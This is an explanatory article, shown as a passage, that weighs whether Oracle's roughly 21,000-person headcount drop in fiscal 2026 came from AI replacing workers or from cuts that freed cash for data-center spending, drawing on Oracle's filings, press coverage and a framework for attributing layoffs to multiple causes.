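# Did AI or cost-cutting drive Oracle's 21,000 job cuts?

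## What happened at Oracle between 2025 and 2026

Oracle is an American technology company that sells databases, business applications, servers, consulting and, increasingly, cloud computing, in which customers rent software or computing capacity that Oracle runs in data centers. Its annual report for the twelve months to 31 May 2026, *Form 10-K* (2026), was filed on 22 June and lists about 141,000 employees, down from about 162,000 a year earlier. Oracle also told investors that its own use of AI had led to some of the reductions. Over the same twelve months, it more than doubled its capital expenditure, chiefly to build data centers. Reporters and analysts have since disagreed about whether the job cuts resulted from Oracle's use of AI or from this spending.

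Companies listed in the US must file an annual report, called a Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Oracle's annual report covers its fiscal year, which runs from 1 June to 31 May and is named for the year it ends in, so fiscal 2026 means June 2025 to May 2026. Capital expenditure is the cash a company spends on long-lived assets, which at Oracle are mainly data centers and the equipment inside them. Free cash flow is the cash from operations minus capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell shares or assets, or spend its cash reserves.

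### From databases to data centers

Oracle built its business on selling software licenses, and customers nearly always bought a support contract with them. Those contracts still brought in $19.8 billion of the company's $67.4 billion revenue in fiscal 2026, but they grew by only 1%, and sales of new licenses fell by 9%. The growth came from Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), which rents out computing capacity, including the specialized chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Its revenue rose 77% that year, to $18.1 billion. Cloud services of all kinds rose from 37% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2024 to 51% in fiscal 2026.

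A few very large customers account for much of Oracle's backlog, the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. The backlog grew from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $638 billion a year later, more than nine times Oracle's revenue for fiscal 2026. Oracle reported that it signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers in the quarter from June to August 2025 alone. In 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also agreed to take 4.5 gigawatts of US data center capacity from Oracle, according to Engadget's *Oracle laid off 21,000 employees over the past year*.

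A backlog of this kind takes cash long before it brings any in. Oracle has to secure a building and a power supply, then install servers and chips and get them running, before the customer can use them. It then records the revenue gradually, over the term of the contract or as the customer uses the service. Oracle warned in its annual report that its commitments may require "significant cash outlays before, or in excess of, the revenues" from the new capacity. At the end of August 2025, Oracle had signed $99.8 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers (Oracle, 2025). By the end of May 2026, the figure was $260 billion, for terms of fifteen to nineteen years, whereas Oracle's cloud contracts generally run for one to five.

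Oracle said in March 2026 that, for most of the equipment in its newest large AI contracts, customers either pay in advance or buy the chips themselves and supply them to Oracle. Its free cash flow for fiscal 2026 was still minus $23.7 billion.

### The cuts in order

The first round of cuts came in the summer of 2025, at the start of Oracle's fiscal 2026. Oracle did not say how many jobs it cut. SentiSense's *Oracle Raises Restructuring Budget to $2.1B as AI Reshapes Workforce* reports that more than 3,000 people lost their jobs in August and September, but it is a weak source and its figure needs confirmation. Oracle's accounts, which are more reliable, show $402 million of restructuring costs for June to August 2025, compared with $73 million in the same months of 2024.

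Most of the year's severance went through Oracle's 2026 Restructuring Plan, which management approved during the fiscal year. Gerut (2026) reported in *Oracle is under pressure from more than $100 billion in debt* that Oracle at first expected the plan to cost up to $1.6 billion, mainly in severance. That was about twice the $746 million the company charged under its previous plan over fiscal 2024 and 2025. By the end of November 2025, Oracle had used $826 million of the new budget.

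Charges to the restructuring plan slowed to $156 million between December and February. In early March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was considering thousands of layoffs. The following week, Oracle raised the plan's budget by $500 million, to $2.1 billion, according to CRN's *Oracle Boosts Restructuring Budget To $2.1 Billion Amid AI Growth*. The company had charged $982 million by 28 February, leaving more than half of the larger budget unspent with three months left in the fiscal year. Readers of the filing could infer that a large round of layoffs was close.

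On Tuesday 31 March 2026, Oracle employees received emails telling them that this was their last day. Oracle declined to comment. Quartz, a business news site, citing CNBC and Bloomberg, described thousands of layoffs across the company, on a wider scale than Oracle's usual rolling cuts. The share price rose about 5% that afternoon. Oracle's accounts also indicate that this was the year's heaviest period of cuts. Of the $1.8 billion charged to the restructuring plan by 31 May, about $822 million fell in the final quarter, almost as much as in the whole first half.

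The annual report of 22 June recorded the new headcount and left the budget at $2.1 billion. On 12 August, Tom's Hardware's *Oracle plans more layoffs weeks after spending most of its $2.1 billion* relayed a Business Insider report that managers were listing people to cut, with some teams facing reductions of 10% or more. Oracle reportedly wanted a smaller payroll before its second fiscal quarter began on 1 September. Only about $300 million of the budget remained, and Tom's Hardware reasoned that the new cuts would have to fit within that sum or require a new plan.

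On Friday 11 September, Oracle instead enlarged the old plan again, disclosing a further $700 million for what the filing called "additional actions that we expect to take". This took the total to about $2.8 billion. The next round of layoffs began on Monday 14 September, according to *Oracle told staff on Monday that Monday was their last working day* (Stanciuc, 2026). Employees lost access to company systems before the layoff email reached them, according to Business Standard's *Oracle begins fresh layoffs as AI infrastructure spending keeps rising* (2026), which relied on Business Insider. Oracle offered severance of four weeks of base salary plus one week for each year of service.

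Four days before this round, Oracle (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $19.3 billion, up 30% from a year earlier, with cloud infrastructure revenue up 121%, so falling sales cannot explain the cuts. The company also kept hiring for AI and data center roles, according to *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring* (Hale, 2026). *Oracle Cuts Jobs Across Engineering, Sales, Customer Success* (Millward, 2026) reports that the cuts reached engineering and customer-facing teams, and even OCI.

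Oracle did not disclose how many people it cut in the September round, which appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Its accounts for September to November should show how much of the extra $700 million the round used, but the next full headcount is not due until the annual report for fiscal 2027.

### Why "21,000 layoffs" is loose

When the annual report came out, many outlets took 141,000 from 162,000 and called the result layoffs. Engadget described it as "a more concrete number of people who had lost their jobs". It is something else: a net headcount change, the difference between two year-end staff counts after everyone who joined and everyone who left for any reason. Leaving aside staff who come or go when Oracle buys or sells a business, the relation is

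layoffs = 21,000 + new hires − resignations and retirements

so the true number could lie on either side of 21,000. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people resigned or retired during the year. If Oracle hired 5,000, it laid off 16,000. If it hired 20,000, it laid off 31,000.

Oracle has not published the number of layoffs, and its annual report does not give the other figures needed to calculate it. The company certainly hired people. It filled a fifth of its open posts above entry level internally, which suggests that outsiders took most of the rest. The 31 May headcount may also include people who got notice in the spring, particularly in countries with long notice periods. On that day, Oracle still owed $567 million of the $1.8 billion it had charged to the plan. Both headcounts are approximate, so the difference between them is too.

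The figure of 30,000 is even less reliable. It usually appears as the top of a range. Engadget later wrote that it was "widely reported" that the March emails had gone to between 10,000 and 30,000 people, but did not say who had counted them. SentiSense attributed "up to 30,000" to unnamed analysts and added that Oracle had not confirmed any target.

The most likely origin of the reported count is a research note that the investment bank TD Cowen wrote in January 2026, two months before the emails. According to Quartz, which did not specify the range, the bank estimated that a workforce reduction "in that range" could add $8 billion to $10 billion a year to free cash flow. Spread over 10,000 jobs, the savings would be at least $800,000 per job, which is not credible for a payroll like Oracle's. Over 30,000 jobs, they would be between $267,000 and $333,000 per job, which is high but conceivable.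 TD Cowen was therefore probably writing about tens of thousands of jobs. If so, a few weeks of retelling turned an estimate of what Oracle could save by cutting jobs into a count of people it had cut. This link is plausible but unproven. By September, Stanciuc was likewise presenting the $8 billion to $10 billion as the payroll savings from the cuts.

Oracle has never confirmed the 30,000 figure, and its accounts allow only a rough check. If 30,000 people had left in the spring, Oracle would have had to hire about 9,000 more people over the year than resigned or retired for the net fall to be 21,000. That would be odd for a company shrinking its payroll, unless many of those who got the email were still employed on 31 May. The severance bill does not rule out the figure. Divided among 30,000 people, the $822 million charged in the final quarter is about $27,000 each. On the terms reported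 in September, an employee with Oracle's average tenure of eight years would get twelve weeks' pay, so $27,000 implies a salary of just under $120,000. The 30,000 figure is therefore possible, though it looks high, and nobody outside Oracle has shown it to be right.

*Oracle cuts 21,000 jobs, SEC filing blames AI* (Stan, 2026) cites the annual report for the explanation that Oracle's own adoption of AI made the jobs unnecessary. Quartz had offered a different explanation in the spring, that AI had not replaced these workers at all and that Oracle cut its payroll to free cash for chips and data centers.

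## Five ways AI can be behind a job cut

Both explanations involve AI, as a replacement for staff in Stan's and as an expense in Quartz's. A journalist could defensibly blame AI in a headline on either account, although the two describe quite different events.

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief by three researchers at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, separates layoffs connected to automation from those meant to free cash for AI investment and those that reverse pandemic over-hiring. The research firm Gartner, whose analysis of nearly 1.4 million jobs appears in CFO Brew's *AI layoffs more about ‘repositioning’ than ‘replacement’*, also counts companies that paused hiring because they expected AI to raise productivity. Together, these sources identify four causes: substitution, anticipatory cuts, funding cuts and ordinary restructuring. A fifth term, AI washing,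 means falsely attributing a cut to AI, and it can accompany more than one of these causes.

### Four causes and a label

Substitution means that a company cuts a job because AI already does its work. Evidence for it would be a named task, a tool that was handling the task before the worker left, and figures showing that the work still got done afterwards. *The AI Layoff Taxonomy*, a blog post that sorts such layoffs into seven kinds, puts Salesforce in this category. The software company shrank its customer support staff from 9,000 to 5,000 while its AI agent answered customers. When a company cannot name what AI will change, its plan looks much like plain cost cutting, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

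In an anticipatory cut, managers remove a job now because they expect AI to do its work later. The main evidence is when the company approved the layoffs, when it put the tool into service, and whether it had to rehire people or bring in contractors in between. Such cuts seem to be common. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026), in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential*, surveyed 1,006 executives worldwide. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI, and 21% had made large ones. Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* puts large cuts based on AI already in use at only 2%, apparently from the same survey.

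Expectations of this kind are often wrong. In 2025, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. Companies can still cut jobs because of a wrong forecast, so a tool's later failure does not rule out AI as a reason for the layoff.

A funding cut frees cash for other spending, in this case AI data centers. Fortune (2026) quoted the analyst Conger as saying, "AI’s not replacing jobs, but job cuts are funding AI expenditures." The signs are planned spending that exceeds the company's cash, managers who link the cuts to that spending, and cuts that fall on jobs regardless of what AI can do. Atlassian, an Australian software company, made that link when it said that cutting 1,600 roles would "self-fund further investment in AI",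 as The Irish Times (2026) reported. Without such a statement, a funding cut is harder to prove because nobody can trace a saved salary to a particular server.

Gartner's closest category to job cuts made to fund AI is "repositioning", in which a company shrinks older business units to invest more in AI. Repositioning accounted for 17% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 and 7% in the second, while AI productivity gains accounted for about 1% or less in each half. The category is broader than cuts made to fund AI because it includes companies that lay off salespeople and hire AI engineers. AI tools have also improved a good deal since 2025, so AI may be replacing more workers in 2026 than these figures suggest.

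In ordinary restructuring, a company cuts jobs because of a merger or a change in products or strategy, and would have cut them without AI. Typical examples are a duplicate payroll department after a merger and a team hired for a boom that has ended. Good evidence would be a plan that predates the company's AI tools and AI spending, or similar cuts at competitors that have neither. The word "restructuring" in a layoff letter proves little. Only 1% of laid-off workers whom Gallup surveyed in early 2026 named AI or automation as the primary cause, but Gallup cautioned that reasons such as restructuring and cost-cutting may reflect AI's influence on decisions that workers never saw.

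AI washing is when a company attributes a layoff to AI but made it for other reasons. Showing it takes evidence of both the company's statement and the real reason. Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, describes AI-linked cuts as a signal to investors that a company is modernizing, according to TechSpot. That motive is not enough to show AI washing, because a company that wants to send such a signal may also be telling the truth.

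TechSpot uses "AI washing" more broadly, for any company that presents layoffs as the result of AI tools that are not yet doing the work. That would include many anticipatory cuts. Under the narrower definition, a company that says it is cutting jobs because it expects AI to take over the work, or because it needs the payroll money for data centers, has labeled its cut correctly, even if the cut is rash. If either company claims that AI is already doing the work, it is AI washing. The best-known tally of AI layoffs, kept by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, can't be used to separate accurate labels from AI washing because it records the reasons employers announce.

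### One layoff, several true headlines

"AI caused it" can be true of substitution, anticipatory cuts and funding cuts, but it means something different for each. In a substitution, a company cuts a job because AI can do the work. In an anticipatory cut, the company believes AI will be able to do the work later. In a funding cut, the company needs the money for AI equipment, so it could cut a job that no AI system will ever be able to do.

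The job cuts at Block, the payments company that Jack Dorsey co-founded, can be explained in several ways. Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and Dorsey said that a much smaller team could do more with "the tools we’re building". The cuts were substitution if those tools already worked, or anticipatory if Block was still building them. Conger counted Block among the big spenders whose job cuts pay for AI. *The AI Layoff Taxonomy* classifies the cuts as a removal of management layers, which is closer to ordinary restructuring.

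### Two tests on 100 invented jobs

Two hypothetical questions help to separate the causes. Would the company have cut this job if it had the data center bill but no AI tools for its own work? Would it have cut the job if it had those tools but not the bill? The first question assumes that customers' demand for AI is unchanged, since without that demand the company wouldn't have the bill.

Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs, and we know what would have happened to each one in the imagined worlds. Suppose also that if a job survives in one of those worlds, the company does not cut another in its place.

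| Jobs | Without the tools | Without the bill | What the cut depended on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | survives | still goes | the tools |
| 40 | still goes | survives | the bill |
| 30 | survives | survives | both together |
| 4 | still goes | still goes | either one would have been enough |
| 16 | still goes | still goes | neither; ordinary restructuring |

For the 30 jobs in the middle row, the tools made it possible to manage without these people, but the company would have kept them and done more work if it had not been short of cash. For the four jobs below them, either the tools or the need for cash would have been enough to end them. Removing only the tools or only the bill therefore saves none of the four, just as it saves none of the 16 restructuring jobs. Removing both would save the four but not the 16.

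The tests do not distinguish substitution from anticipation. Jobs cut for either reason would have survived without the tools; in the case of anticipation, managers would have had no basis for their expectations. The difference is whether the tool was already doing the work when the job was cut.

No such table exists for real layoffs. Nobody can observe how a company's year would have gone without its data centers, so an outsider has to infer the answers from accounts, dates, statements and the pattern of the cuts.

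### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Of the 100 jobs, 40 would survive without the tools and 70 would survive without the bill. It is therefore correct to attribute 40% of the cuts to the tools and 70% to the bill. These shares add up to 110%, even before counting the restructuring, because both include the 30 cuts that needed both the tools and the bill.

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades. *On the evolution of concepts* (Pearce and Greenland, 2022) gives an example with 35 cases of disease among people exposed to smoking, asbestos or both. Removing smoking would prevent 30 cases and removing asbestos would prevent 25. These add up to 55 because 21 cases needed both exposures and are counted twice. For the same reason, Our World in Data points out, two causes with shares of 50% and 30% don't necessarily leave 20% unexplained.

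For the shares to add up to 100%, there must be a rule for dividing the jobs that depended on both causes. One rule removes the causes in order and credits each with the additional jobs saved, an approach that *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* sets out formally. In the invented company, removing the tools first saves 40 jobs, and then removing the bill saves another 44. In the opposite order, the bill accounts for 70 and the tools for 14. Averaging the two orders gives 27 for the tools and 57 for the bill, which add up to 100 with the 16 restructuring jobs. Other rules exist, such as the "causal pie weights" in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, and the facts about the 100 jobs don't determine which rule to use.

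So the share of this company's layoff "due to AI" could be 14%, 27% or 40% if AI means only the tools, and 84% if it also means the data centers.

US lawmakers have begun to ask employers to report AI-related layoffs, but their definitions cover different cuts. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, would make companies report layoffs "substantially due to the replacement or automation by artificial intelligence" of workers' functions. That definition is close to substitution and leaves out cuts made to fund AI spending. Connecticut's test is looser. Since 1 October 2026, employers there that give formal notice of layoffs have had to tell the state whether the cuts are "related to" their use of AI or another technological change, according to the law firm Proskauer. An anticipatory cut might well qualify, but it is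 less clear whether a cut that pays for data centers for other companies' use would.

A draft bill in the House of Representatives went further in June 2026. It would require employers to estimate the percentage of job losses attributable to AI when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The summary mentions no rule for job losses with more than one cause. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* adds that the draft would protect estimates made in good faith and leave the Labor Department to explain how to judge a "substantial factor". On that basis, the invented company could honestly report either 14% or 40%.

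### Hard cases

A company makes an anticipatory cut if it lays off its support team in March for a chatbot that does not work properly until September. The cut is still anticipatory even if the chatbot later works well, because managers were acting on a forecast in March. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told The Irish Times that she increasingly sees boards order the automation of large numbers of customer service jobs. Boards can easily give such orders before the software is ready. If the company in this example announces in March that the chatbot has taken over the team's work, it is also AI washing.

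A programmer may lose her job even if no AI system does all of it, because colleagues who use coding agents can absorb her work. This still counts as substitution if the agents gave them the capacity to do so. SIEPR cites research in which AI tools improved software development by 10% to 30%, depending on the company. At 25%, eight programmers can produce what ten did before. Whether two leave depends on how much software the company wants, and a company with cash to spare might keep all ten and build more. Many such cuts therefore belong with the 30 that needed both the tools and the bill. If the remaining eight drop projects or work longer hours, the agents did not replace anyone, and a funding cut becomes the more likely explanation.

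The definitions fit less well when a company closes a product because its customers have moved to AI tools. The staff would have lost their jobs even if the company had used no AI tools itself and had no data center bill, so these cuts fail both tests. But the jobs would probably have survived in a world without AI, so the cuts aren't ordinary restructuring in the strict sense either. It makes sense to call them restructuring caused by AI competition and to exclude them from any count of work that AI took over inside the company.

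The last case probably matters most for a large layoff. Suppose the finance department decides that 1,000 jobs must go to pay for data centers, and a manager picks the 1,000 whose work AI can most easily cover. Without AI, the company would still have cut 1,000 jobs, but some different people would have lost theirs. AI made the difference for employees who were picked only because it could cover their work, but it didn't change the total, so the layoff as a whole is a funding cut. A list of lost jobs that included many programmers and support staff would therefore show how the company chose whom to cut, but not why it cut so many.

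## What Oracle's annual report says about AI and the cuts

Oracle named AI as a reason for its job cuts in two passages of its annual report. Reporters mostly quoted a sentence from its warnings to investors, but the passage in the notes to the financial statements is in some ways better evidence. Neither passage gives AI's share of the cuts.

### The warning

US companies have to include risk factors in their annual reports, passages that describe what could harm the business. One of Oracle's, on page 22, is headed "Our periodic workforce restructurings and reorganizations can be disruptive". In it, Oracle says it has adjusted its workforce under its existing restructuring plan, and will continue to do so, because of changes in management, products and strategy, performance issues, acquisitions, and "other internal and external considerations".

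The sentence about AI comes after that list and begins with "In addition". "The adoption and deployment of AI technologies across our operations", Oracle wrote, "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce". The rest of the risk factor describes the possible harm: higher restructuring costs, lower productivity, the loss of skilled people and their knowledge, poor morale, and failure to achieve the expected savings.

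Read literally, the sentence would be true whether AI had ended 200 jobs or 20,000. "Reductions" is also broader than "layoffs", since a company also reduces its workforce when it leaves a post empty after a resignation. "In addition" leaves it unclear whether the AI reductions were part of the restructuring plan or separate from it.

The sentence concerns Oracle's own use of AI, so it does not describe a cut made to pay for customers' data centers. It best fits substitution, but it could also describe an anticipatory cut if managers let people go while still introducing the tools. A shortage of cash could still be a joint cause, because Oracle could truthfully write the same sentence about jobs it would not have cut without both the tools and the data center bill.

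Oracle did not connect its sentence about AI to the figure of 21,000. The report's workforce section, twelve pages before that sentence, gives only the latest headcount and no reason for the fall. Reporters calculated the 21,000 drop themselves and put it next to the AI sentence.

### Management's discussion and Note 7

The restructuring passage in management's discussion of the year's results does not mention AI. Oracle wrote that management approved the 2026 Restructuring Plan to improve efficiency, and that most of the plan's initiatives supported the company's emphasis on cloud products. Investments in the cloud business, including its "second-generation cloud infrastructure", offset some of the savings.

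That sounds more like moving money from one part of the company to another than AI taking over work. But the wording may be old, since Oracle was already calling its cloud "second-generation" in 2018, years before its large AI contracts. Elsewhere in the discussion, Oracle reported that sales and marketing expenses fell by $320 million, mainly because of lower employee-related expenses, and again did not cite AI.

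AI appears in management's explanation of the cuts as well as in the lawyers' warning. Management's discussion refers readers to Note 7 of the financial statements for more about the plan. According to that note, on page 86, management adopted the plan to carry out "certain strategic measures" and to improve operational efficiency, "including through the adoption and integration of AI technologies across certain functions" and other activities.

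*Did Oracle Need To Fire 21,000 Because It Is In Trouble?*, McIntyre's article for the financial site 24/7 Wall St., quotes part of this passage. The quotation omits both limits on AI's role because it starts after the strategic measures and stops before "across certain functions". In the full sentence, AI is one means to one of the plan's two aims, and only in some parts of the company.

Note 7 is stronger evidence than the risk factor in one respect, because it describes the plan instead of warning investors about risks. It is also part of the audited financial statements, although an auditor can check severance charges much more easily than motives. But the note gives the plan's purpose and not its results, and a company that sets out to save labor with AI may find that the tools save very little.

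Oracle wrote in the risk factor that reductions had already happened, which partly fills that gap. Together, the passages support the conclusion that management intended AI to save some labor and believes it has. They do not show how much, and Note 7 breaks down the plan's charges by line of business, not by reason.

### When AI entered the filings

Oracle's earlier reports help to date the change.

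| Period covered | Passage | Reasons Oracle gave | AI named? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to May 2025 | Workforce risk factor | Management, products, performance, strategy, acquisitions, other | No |
| Quarter to August 2025 | Restructuring note | Efficiency, acquisitions, other operational activities | No |
| Half-year to November 2025 | Restructuring note | The same | No |
| Year to May 2026 | Workforce risk factor | The same list as in 2025, then AI | Yes, as a cause of past reductions |
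| Year to May 2026 | Management's discussion | Efficiency, emphasis on cloud products | No, but refers to Note 7 |
| Year to May 2026 | Restructuring note (Note 7) | Strategic measures, efficiency | Yes, as a means to efficiency |

In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Oracle (2025) used the same heading for the workforce risk factor and the same list of reasons, but without the AI sentence. It also warned of "temporarily reduced productivity while employees adjust to the restructuring". A year later, it warned of reduced productivity without calling it temporary. It also added a sentence to the next risk factor, about keeping and hiring staff, saying that AI tools may require new skills and that Oracle may fail to retrain its employees. Whoever revised these pages in 2026 was evidently thinking about AI.

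Oracle changed the wording of its restructuring note during the fiscal year. In its report for the quarter to 31 August 2025, it described the new plan as a way to improve efficiency "due to our acquisitions and certain other operational activities". Oracle (2025) repeated those words in its next quarterly report, for the period to 30 November. By then, the company had recorded 46% of the year's charges to the plan. It added the AI wording later, in either the March 2026 quarterly report or the June annual report. CRN's coverage of the March filing reported the larger budget but quoted no reason for it.

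One explanation is that the plan changed. According to Note 7, management "further supplemented" the plan during the year, and the additional cuts may have depended more on AI than the original ones. Another is that Oracle kept much the same plan and described it differently.

The early wording is poor evidence that AI played no part in the 2025 cuts, because Oracle had described its 2024 plan in almost identical terms and probably reused the text without much thought. The mention of acquisitions is equally poor evidence of why people lost their jobs in the summer of 2025. The later edit deserves more weight because someone chose to make it. It is consistent with AI playing a growing role in the spring cuts, although Oracle might have made the same edit just because investors had become keener to hear about AI.

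### What the lawyers' approval is worth

The Next Web's *Oracle cut 21,000 jobs this year* (2026) treats the risk factor as unusually strong evidence. Chief executives can make loose claims about AI on a call with analysts, but here, the article argues, "the company's lawyers are comfortable telling regulators" the same thing. It calls the filing the most candid admission yet that AI is replacing jobs at scale. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

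1. Oracle's lawyers checked the sentence before the company filed it.
2. A false statement in an annual report can lead to lawsuits and penalties.
3. The lawyers would therefore have kept the sentence only if Oracle could support it.
4. What Oracle can support is that AI is replacing its workers on a large scale.

Nobody outside Oracle knows who wrote the sentence, but a company that large almost certainly had lawyers review its annual report before filing it.

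Oracle can also be liable for what it says in the report, including the risk factors. The main rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, forbids untrue statements of material fact and misleading half-truths in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. To win damages, an investor has to show that a statement was false or misleading on a point that matters to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money because of it.

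When a company sells registered shares or bonds, its offering documents often incorporate its annual report. Buyers can then sue the company over a material misstatement in the report under Section 11 of the Securities Act without having to prove intent. Oracle sold $43 billion of bonds in fiscal 2026. Its chief executives and chief financial officer must also certify that, to their knowledge, the annual report contains no untrue statement of a material fact.

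US law gives companies some protection for predictions that turn out wrong if they include meaningful warnings. Oracle invokes this protection on the first page of its report, where it separates forward-looking statements from "statements of historical fact". In the sentence about AI, "may continue to result" is a prediction and can qualify for protection, but "have resulted" cannot because it is a claim about the past.

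Oracle therefore probably had some evidence for its claim about the past, but the claim is so modest that it needs very little. If AI had allowed Oracle to shrink a few teams, the claim would be true even if nearly all the other cuts had different causes. Oracle's silence about AI's share of the cuts is not fraudulent in itself either. The US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that private investors can sue over an omission under the relevant part of Rule 10b-5 only if it makes another statement misleading.

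The lawyers also had a reason other than candor to include the sentence, because some courts have let investors sue companies for presenting a risk as hypothetical when it had already materialized. Facebook, for example, warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A federal appeals court allowed part of the investors' case to go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal the following year without deciding the question.

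A cautious company writes that something has happened and may happen again. Oracle uses this wording for ordinary problems. It says it has "faced, and may continue to face" difficulty finding power for its data centers, and that its restructurings "have resulted, and may in the future result" in higher costs. Once Oracle knew of any significant AI-related reductions, it was safer to mention them.

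Oracle also loses little by adding a warning. If it cuts experienced engineers because of AI, its services later suffer, and investors complain that it hid the danger, it can point to the warning on page 22. Legal review is better at catching a risk the company has left out than one it has overstated.

Although the wording is formulaic, its past tense suggests that Oracle's drafters knew of actual cases in which AI had reduced the workforce. They could have written only that AI "may" do so, just as they wrote on the same page that Oracle "may not be successful in reskilling current employees", without claiming that it had already failed.

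McIntyre is less charitable and reads the AI explanation as cover for a company in financial trouble. Oracle does have a motive to play up AI, because it sells AI software meant to make customers' operations leaner, and its own smaller workforce helps advertise that software. But the sentence about AI is on page 22 of a regulatory filing, between warnings about technical support and key employees. That is an unlikely place to advertise, so the sentence is more likely to be true and limited than to be a cover story.

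The Next Web writes that Oracle "puts the substitution in writing", but Oracle did not state the scale of that substitution. It seems large because of the 21,000 figure, which Oracle did not attribute to AI.

### From "in addition" to "blames AI"

The Next Web wrote in its headline that the filing "explicitly blames AI". The article quotes the AI sentence accurately but omits the other reasons listed before it. The full headline of CXM's *Oracle Cut 21,000 Jobs Last Year* (2026) cites the filing as saying AI was "a Big Part of Why", although Oracle did not say how big a part it played. McIntyre went furthest, writing that Oracle had fired 21,000 people and "said they were being replaced by AI". Oracle said this about some of the reductions, not all of them, and McIntyre himself goes on to doubt the explanation.

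The financial news agency RTTNews distorted the filing more subtly, including every reason but reversing their order. The filing lists management changes, product changes and other reasons first, then adds AI. RTTNews reported the AI sentence first, then wrote that Oracle was adjusting its workforce for the other reasons "in addition to AI impact".

Some headlines were less accurate than their articles. HRD's headline, *Oracle's workforce down 21,000 amid AI-driven restructuring*, presents AI as the main driver, but the article describes AI adoption as one of the plan's factors.

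Several reports were more accurate. *Oracle says AI strategy partly responsible for 21,000 redundancies* (Hale, 2026) described the cause correctly, but the word "redundancies" treats the net change in headcount as a count of layoffs. Engadget made the same mistake, though its headline correctly called AI "one of the reasons". Verdict (2026) was right about both the cause and the count, reporting a 13% fall in headcount and listing AI alongside management changes, products, performance, strategy and acquisitions. Quartz (2026) was among the few to use Note 7 as well as the risk factor, and it described the restructuring plan as an attempt to improve efficiency through AI "among other things".

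## The case that AI was doing the work

The evidence that AI replaced Oracle's workers goes beyond its annual report. Three weeks before the layoff emails of 31 March, Oracle told investors that AI coding tools let it build more software with fewer people. Earlier in March, two people told Bloomberg that the coming cuts would fall on the kinds of jobs Oracle expected AI to take over. The company's results also fit this explanation. Revenue rose 17% in fiscal 2026 while the workforce shrank 13%, and the services business brought in 10% more revenue with slightly lower expenses.

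Oracle was also better placed than most companies to use AI in this way. It rents out AI chips and sells AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026, 43,000 of its remaining 141,000 employees worked in research and development, where much of the job is writing software.

Oracle clearly earned more with fewer people. It is harder to show that AI made the difference.

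### What executives said in March, June and September

Oracle made its strongest claim in its results release of 10 March 2026. Oracle (2026) wrote that AI models had become so efficient at generating code that it had been restructuring its product development teams into "smaller, more agile and productive groups". It said the technology was enabling it to "build more software in less time with fewer people".

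Oracle comes close here to saying that AI was replacing workers. It named the task and the tool, and wrote that the change was already under way. It made the claim before the layoffs, though after Bloomberg had reported that they were coming. But Oracle gave no team sizes and did not write that anyone had lost a job. "Fewer people" may only mean fewer people per product, since a company can split a team of 40 into four teams of ten without laying anyone off.

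On that day's call with analysts, Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said that AI coding tools were enabling "smaller engineering teams" to deliver more complete products more quickly, the technology site Gizmodo reported. The trade publication CIO Dive gives the example of three applications for managing customer relations that small teams had built, one of which Oracle had used to launch its new website. Building these new products with small teams may have saved Oracle from hiring, but it does not show that AI took over the work of existing employees.

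Oracle's executives had good reason in March to describe their programmers as unusually productive if they wanted Oracle to look like a winner from AI. Investors had sold software shares the month before, fearing that AI would make software companies obsolete, a scenario nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse" after "software as a service". Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, told analysts that the SaaSpocalypse "applies to others", according to CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings*. Still, the claim was not new, since Ellison had been talking about AI application generators since September 2025, as CRN's *Oracle Q1 Earnings* reported.

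By June, Oracle was saying less about team size. In its results release, Oracle (2026) attributed record operating profit to revenue growth and "operating efficiency actions taken during the quarter". The quarter ran from March to May, so these actions almost certainly included the layoffs, but Oracle did not connect them to AI. On the earnings call, chief financial officer Hilary Maxson also attributed lower operating costs to "efficiency actions", according to the machine-generated transcript in Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*.

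Clay Magouyrk, the other chief executive, came closest to the subject, calling coding by AI agents the clearest example of AI delivering value and saying that Oracle used these tools itself and saw "no slowdown in our own demand". He did not say that they had allowed Oracle to employ fewer people. Nobody on the call, including the analysts, mentioned the job cuts.

The transcript calls for some caution because it gives the two chief executives' names as "Mike Cecilia" and "Clay McGirt". Dolphin Research's *Oracle (Trans)* (2026), an edited version of the call, matches it on Magouyrk's remarks but differs on Maxson's forecast. In Moomoo's version, she expected data center operating costs to fall slightly in fiscal 2027. In Dolphin Research's version, she expected operating expenses in general to fall slightly, which is more plausible because Oracle was adding data centers quickly. In that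 version, Oracle planned to increase its revenue by about a third while spending slightly less on areas such as sales, development and administration. Maxson again attributed the saving to efficiency measures, without naming AI.

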